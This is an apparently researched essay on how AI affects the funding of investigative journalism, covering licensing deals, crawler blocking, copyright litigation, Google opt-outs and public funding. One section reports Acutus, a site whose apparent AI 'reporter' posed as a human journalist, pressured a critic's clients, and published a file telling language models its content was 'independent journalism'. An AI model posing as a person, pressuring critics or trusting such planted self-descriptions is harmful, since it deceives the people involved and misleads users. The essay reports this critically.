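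Neutral judges are hard to find. Tani asked a leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Tani's own outlet, Semafor, had accepted sponsorship in 2024 from Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest backer, for an AI-assisted news feed.

Who funded a story matters less when readers can check it for themselves. The NBC report concerned legal documents that the nonprofits had received, so its truth did not depend on who paid the reporter. Readers should be more careful with a story that rests on a reporter's choice of experts, because a funder's outlook could affect that choice without anyone misstating a fact.

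### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, got an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. He gave the headline in advance, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston, who describes what he found in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

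Johnston runs The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit that campaigns for more openness from AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where his article appeared. OpenAI had subpoenaed The Midas Project and Encode the year before, and Johnston says that an anonymous account, which he connects to the same political network, had attacked him online. He is therefore not a neutral investigator, but much of his evidence was on Acutus's public website, where others could check it.

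The site named no editors or writers and had published 94 articles since late December. Johnston ran them through Pangram's AI detector, which classified 69 per cent as fully AI-written, another 28 per cent as partly so, and only three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggests that it used AI to write articles. The code contained a form with a field for background that the AI should use "when generating questions and writing the story", and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Some records kept the AI's original wording next to a suggested correction.

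The site's software also reviewed each article, and the review records were public. The median time between the first correction and the last was 44 seconds, and someone typically pressed the publish button 10 seconds later. In 42 of the 94 cases, the software's overall verdict was that the article needed revision, and Acutus published all 42.

The code supports the idea that Chen was a program, though less directly. It mentions an "AI interviewer" and interviews that an "agent" submits. Johnston found no reporter of that name at Acutus. The campaign group PauseAI says Chen contacted it too, in February, about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism" (PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*). Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, gave the site an interview and described it on LinkedIn as the work of independent journalists, but if Johnston is right,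 the questions he answered came from software.

At least one article could have done real damage. John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI risk, made a remark on his podcast about people burning down data centers. Acutus then contacted his video company's clients and asked whether they would keep working with him. Reporters sometimes ask an employer for comment, but a program can put this kind of pressure on hundreds of critics at almost no cost.

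Who ran the site is much less certain. Only four posts on X had linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, the president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes, and its articles often favoured the interests of Novus's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston infers from this that the super PAC "may be using Acutus to push its political agenda".

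Linking Acutus's AI articles to Leading the Future requires three things to be true: Novus runs Acutus, it published the articles for Targeted Victory, and Targeted Victory was acting for Leading the Future. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the other two rest mainly on a client list and similar talking points. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the one before, the chance of all three being true would be 34 per cent (0.7³). Only about 15 per cent of Acutus's articles were about AI, and others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates, so a public relations firm could have been serving several clients or advertising its own services.

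The claim in Johnston's headline that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it" goes further than the text of his article. Other outlets repeated the link with varying care. Landymore called it "circumstantial" and said OpenAI had not replied to his questions. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI, which Johnston's evidence does not establish.

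OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. In a general statement on 1 June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given no money to any super PAC, that it does not direct Leading the Future and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. The statement, which does not mention Acutus, also said that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing (faking public support).

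Transformer reported evidence that complicates the denial. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. In a text message in May, he told the publication that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. Days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside contractor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Johnston's group and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. That makes covert tactics by the network's contractors more plausible, but it doesn't show that Acutus was one of them. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, is itself involved in the wider argument.

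Acutus had almost no readers and stopped publishing after Johnston's article, so it seems to have failed as propaganda aimed at people. It may also have been aimed at AI models. The site let any publisher reprint its articles for free, gave several AI companies' crawlers explicit permission to copy them, and included a file, written for language models, that described its content as "independent journalism". A chatbot that relied on that description could have passed on an Acutus article to someone who had never heard of the site.

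## Whether licensing, lawsuits, regulation or donations can replace the lost money

Acutus let AI companies copy its articles for free. Most newspapers want to be paid for the same access, and a few large ones have been. In May 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that a deal between OpenAI and the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's software. This is one of the largest known deals, but at about $50 million a year it equals roughly 0.6 per cent of News Corp's revenue, which was about $8.5 billion in the year to June 2025.

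The fee raises profit by a larger percentage than revenue, because News Corp had already paid to produce the articles. But credits can't pay a reporter's salary, and neither company promised that the cash would go to reporting, so News Corp can spend it on investigations, property websites or dividends.

### What licences pay and who gets them

Many of the known deals pay a flat fee for a fixed period, however often the developer's products use the articles. Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, just under 1 per cent of the Times's revenue, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. Fees of this size would not make up for a large fall in visits. A deal worth 0.6 per cent of revenue would bring Reach, the owner of the Mirror, about £1.4 million every six months. Reach's digital revenue fell by £6.9 million in the first half of 2026, though AI search probably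 caused only part of that.

Flat licensing fees go mainly to big publishers, because each contract takes lawyers' time on both sides and a developer gains little from one more small archive. A former Google employee told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Nonprofit newsrooms have mostly received grants and software credits instead. Even if a nonprofit with revenue of $3 million got a licence worth the same share of its revenue as News Corp's, 0.6 per cent, it would receive $18,000 a year, less than half the cost of the Post and Courier's first "Uncovered" story.

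More outlets can join systems that pay per use. ProRata, an AI company, makes a search box that publishers put on their sites. The box answers readers' questions from the articles of more than 200 licensed partners and shows an advertisement with the answer. ProRata gives half of the revenue to the publishers whose articles it used, in proportion to how much each contributed to the answer. Other systems charge a crawler's operator a small sum for every page copied.

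If advertisements bring in $20 per thousand AI answers and publishers share $10 of that, an outlet that supplies a quarter of each answer gets $2.50. It would need to contribute to about 15 million answers to earn the $38,000 that the Post and Courier spent on its investigation. Few people will ever ask about South Carolina's gas authorities, compared with the millions who ask about recipes and football. An investigation may keep earning for years if voters look up the politician it exposed, but the software could also take the finding from a rival's rewrite, in which case the rival would get the money.

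Marketplaces let publishers post their prices and terms instead of signing a separate contract with each AI company. AI companies buy what they need, and an intermediary handles the payments. Amazon and Microsoft are trying this approach. A marketplace saves small outlets the legal costs, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy, and the price will be low if the same facts are available elsewhere.

Some publishers negotiate together because a developer that can do without any one newspaper would find it much harder to do without all of them. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a nonprofit, wants to sell AI companies a single licence covering all its members, much as music-rights societies do for songs. When the Reuters Institute described it, RSL had about 1,500 media members, including The Guardian and the Associated Press, but the licence was not yet active. British publishers including the BBC and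 the Financial Times have founded a looser group, SPUR, to agree on technical standards and a licensing framework, but its members still make their own deals.

Denmark has gone furthest in negotiating collectively. Almost its entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one body, the DPCMO. The DPCMO has interim agreements with Google and four other search engines over the snippets they show in results, but it is still arguing with Google about the price. It has no deal with OpenAI. Karen Rønde, the DPCMO's chief executive, says OpenAI does not dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them, and in February 2026 the DPCMO announced a lawsuit. Negotiating together evidently doesn't guarantee payment, at least in a country of six million people whose articles a developer may feel it can do without.

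### What happened when publishers blocked crawlers

Publishers can't easily sell access to articles that crawlers copy anyway, so many have tried to keep the crawlers out. They usually use robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may copy which pages of a website. A newspaper can disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still allow search engine crawlers. But the file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it.

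Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, examined what blocking did to 30 large news sites, including those of CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. About 75 per cent of them blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. They did so in different weeks, which allowed Zhao and Berman to compare sites that had just started blocking with sites that had not yet done so or never did. Over the next six weeks, weekly visits to the blocking sites fell by about 7 per cent relative to the others. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates:

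| Source of data | Change in weekly visits | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb (estimates of all visits) | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush (estimates of all visits) | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Comscore (a panel of US households) | −6% | −14% to +2% |

Comscore's panel is the most useful check because it records only people's browsing, while the other two services may count some visits by bots. The panel's estimated loss is about the same size, but the true loss could be zero, and a different statistical method gives an estimate of only 2 per cent. In the data covering a longer period, the effect is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

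Zhao and Berman tested several other explanations for the loss. A fall in traffic did not make a site more likely to start blocking, and randomly chosen blocking dates produced no comparable loss. Of the 24 sites that blocked AI crawlers, 19 changed nothing else in the file at about the same time. But only six sites never blocked them, so the comparison group was small.

The researchers suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The timing makes this doubtful. Blocking a training crawler doesn't change a model that has already been trained, and most ChatGPT users in 2023 had a version that couldn't search the web. The 7 per cent fall is therefore better evidence that blocking brought no quick gain in readers than that it drove them away.

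Smaller sites show no sign of a loss. For those ranked 101st to 500th in traffic, the estimate was a 2 per cent rise, with a range from a 9 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. Most nonprofit investigative outlets are probably smaller still, so they may risk little by blocking.

The study also found that editorial job postings fell after ChatGPT's release, but more gradually than postings for other jobs at the same publishers, so their share of the total rose. This is mild evidence against the idea that publishers immediately replaced writers with AI. We can infer little from it about investigations, because the editorial category includes technical writers and "content specialists", and a company can advertise jobs while its staff is shrinking. The publishers did not produce more text, but compared with large retail sites, their pages gained 68 per cent more interactive elements, such as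 buttons and forms, and 50 per cent more advertising and tracking components.

The main analysis ends before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, so it can't show what a newspaper would gain or lose by withdrawing from them now. Blocking also earns nothing by itself. If a site with ten million page views a month permanently lost 7 per cent of them, it would give up roughly $76,000 to $260,000 a year in display advertising, at the rates Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate. A publisher might accept that loss to strengthen its position in licensing talks, as Zhao and Berman point out, but it would need a developer willing to pay more than it lost.

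### The copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Developers would have more reason to pay publishers if courts ruled that they needed permission to use their work. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have brought related cases, including two nonprofits known for investigations, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting. Both sides have asked a federal judge in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but the judge had not ruled by early November 2026.

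The main dispute is about fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training a model on articles is fair use. In their reply of 23 October, the publishers dispute that either training or retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches articles to write an answer, is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also deny that putting an article on the web gives AI companies an implied licence to copy it. In their own motion, the publishers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and that OpenAI's software removed copyright notices, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment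 brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

The US government has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive briefs, including the government's and one joined by the Pulitzer-winning journalist Ron Suskind. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that the selection mentions no brief for the publishers and omits one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

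Under a ruling along Wikimedia's lines, developers could train for free but would have to pay for any articles their products reproduce, or stop reproducing them. That would still help newspapers, because they lose readers to chatbots' answers. It would protect investigations less well than feature writing, however, because copyright doesn't cover facts. A chatbot could report a newspaper's findings in its own words without paying.

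The publishers say that the developers infringed 10.8 million works. US law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each registered work, which would come to $8.1 billion. The court could award far less if it counts all the articles in a newspaper issue as one work, or nothing if it accepts the fair use defence. Any award would go to the publishers that sued, and they could spend it as they liked.

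Suing is also expensive. The Times spent nearly $11 million on its AI litigation in 2024, enough to pay for about 50 series like the News & Observer's on probation. The Intercept could not sue for ordinary infringement because it had not registered its articles with the US Copyright Office, so its claim concerns the removal of copyright notices. A local site with five employees is unlikely to have registered every story or to be able to afford years in court, but it could benefit if the Times won and developers began to license more widely.

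### Opting out of Google's AI answers

A newspaper can't use robots.txt to keep its articles out of Google's AI Overviews without risking its place in ordinary search results, because Google uses the same crawler for both. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over this in September 2025. It argues that Google uses its dominance in search to make publishers supply material for its AI answers for free. Google says the claims have no merit and that AI Overviews send visitors to a wider range of sites.

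In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into the same practice. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and whether publishers can refuse without losing search traffic. The investigation has no deadline. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the money would go to the EU's budget. Publishers would gain only if the Commission also made Google change its terms or if they later won damages.

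Britain already requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI features while staying in ordinary search. The Competition and Markets Authority imposed this requirement on 3 June 2026 in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Publishers can opt out of both AI training and the use of their pages to write answers. Google may not rank a site lower for opting out, or get around an opt-out by acquiring the same content from another source. It must credit its sources clearly and give publishers detailed figures on how people use their content in AI answers. Most of the rules took effect on 3 December 2026 and apply to answers shown to people in the UK. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

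Google has extended some of this to the rest of the world. By 31 August its opt-out setting had reached every site, according to Relevant Audience's *Google's AI opt-out control is now live on every site*. This gave American publishers an opt-out that the US Justice Department had requested in its antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, but that the judge had not ordered.

The notice does not require Google to pay publishers. The CMA hopes that being able to opt out will strengthen publishers' bargaining position, and its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) says it will watch for deals with Google as a sign that the rules are working. It may propose further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA decided that separate crawlers would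 be about as effective as better controls but less proportionate.

A newspaper may gain nothing by opting out of Google's AI summaries if others stay in. Suppose Google can write a summary from any of five newspapers' articles and one of them withdraws. The summary still appears, built from the other four, and still pushes that newspaper's ordinary link down the page, but no longer links to it. The summary would disappear and stop taking clicks from them only if all five withdrew. Each newspaper would be better off if they all left, but has little reason to leave first. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* also predicts that opt-outs will not weaken Google.

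Investigations are a partial exception, because for a while only one newspaper has the findings. If it withholds them from AI answers, Google has nothing to summarise and readers have to click through to the article. A newspaper could withhold its investigations and leave its weather and sport in AI answers. It may not have to wait for page-by-page controls, since Google's setting already lets owners control a section of a site separately if they have registered it as its own property (PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*). The advantage ends once a rival repeats the findings, because the British rule against getting round an opt-out protects only the newspaper's own article.

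### The objection that payment rules help the wrong people

Critics of compulsory payment warn that the biggest publishers will collect most of the money, and Australia's experience gives them some support. Under a 2021 law, Google and Facebook could be forced into arbitration if they did not reach deals with news publishers. Rod Sims, the regulator who designed the law, estimated that the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year. Large companies such as News Corp and Nine did well, but Facebook refused to deal with SBS, a public broadcaster, or The Conversation, a nonprofit.

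Large publishers already get most of the money when developers choose whom to pay. Under a collective licence or a law, how much small outlets get depends on how the rules are designed. A collective licence can offer every member the same terms, and a law can reserve part of the money for small outlets. But if a collective divides its income by the number of articles or clicks, its largest members will still receive most of it.

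Another objection is that narrowing fair use would entrench the richest AI developers. OpenAI can afford to pay News Corp $50 million a year, but a university or a start-up can't. OpenAI quotes briefs from groups including library associations, the American Council of the Blind and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Reporters also depend on fair use. They quote leaked memos without permission, and The New York Times ran image-recognition software on pictures to investigate Grok.

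Publishers can answer that US law lists news reporting among the purposes that fair use is meant to protect, and that a reporter who analyses pictures to expose abuse does not compete with the people who made them. A rule limited to AI answers that reproduce articles, as Wikimedia proposes, would also leave small developers free to train models. These are strong arguments for a ban on unlicensed copying in AI answers, but much weaker ones for a general duty to license training data, which could make the software that small newsrooms use more expensive.

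### Levies and public money

Governments can also make technology companies contribute to a common fund, whether or not they have copied anything. Canada comes close to this. Under its Online News Act, Google pays C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a body that divides the money among news organisations mainly by the hours their journalists work. This suits investigations better than payment per click, because a reporter who publishes three stories a year counts for as much as one who spends the same hours rewriting press releases.

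A company can avoid such payments by dropping the news. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023, so it pays nothing under the law. Publishers there have lost a way to reach readers. An AI company might do the same by leaving a country's newspapers out of its answers. A general tax on digital advertising or AI revenue would be harder to escape, because a company would owe it whether or not it carried news.

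Governments that spend tax money directly can choose what to support. Since 2023 Canada has refunded 35 per cent of the first C$85,000 of an eligible newsroom employee's pay, or up to C$29,750 a year. In Britain the BBC spends about £8 million of licence-fee money a year on 165 reporters who work in other companies' newsrooms and cover local councils. They mainly do regular coverage rather than long investigations, but their work means a reporter is present when a council discusses an unusual contract.

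Government funding could make investigative reporters depend on the officials they investigate. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after President Trump accused the national broadcasters of bias. Foreign governments can also cut off funding. When the United States froze its foreign aid that year, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an international network of investigative reporters, laid off about a fifth of its staff. A tax credit with fixed criteria gives politicians fewer chances to punish a particular newsroom than a grant they renew every year, though somebody still has to decide who counts as a journalist.

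### What it would cost to pay for investigations alone

American newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell by about $39 billion between 2005 and 2022. No remedy comes close to replacing that. Press Forward, a coalition of foundations that support local news, promised $500 million over five years when it began in 2023. That is $100 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the lost annual revenue.

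Investigations are only a small part of what that advertising paid for. The 50 outlets that Turkel, Saha and colleagues studied may have published about 430 investigations in 2019, if each consisted of ten articles. The total cost would be about $16 million if each investigation cost the $38,000 that the Post and Courier spent, or $93 million at the News & Observer's $216,500. These rough figures suggest that foundations could pay for a large share of American investigative reporting, even though they could not support the newspapers that used to do it.

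Donations and grants are also the most likely to reach investigative work, because a donor can give to a specific investigation or team, as the Post and Courier's readers did. Payments based on the number of journalists are the next best, since they at least make reporters cheaper to employ. Licence fees, damages and revenue from clicks recovered from Google go into a publisher's general funds. That money could save an investigative team at a paper whose owner wants one, but at an indebted chain such as McClatchy, much of it might go to lenders.

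Donations carry their own risks. Foundations choose subjects that interest them, and their grants often end after two or three years, which may be too short for an investigation. The dispute over the Tarbell Center shows how awkward it becomes when a funder has a stake in the story. A newsroom is safer with many small donors. If a reader who gives $15 a month cancels over a story, the newsroom loses $180 a year, while a foundation that leaves could take a third of the budget.

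The estimate of $16 million to $93 million also leaves out much of what investigations depend on. It covers the reporters, editors and lawyers who work on a story after it has been found, but not the housing reporter who heard from Connecticut renters whose cars had vanished, or the years she spent getting to know the people who called her.
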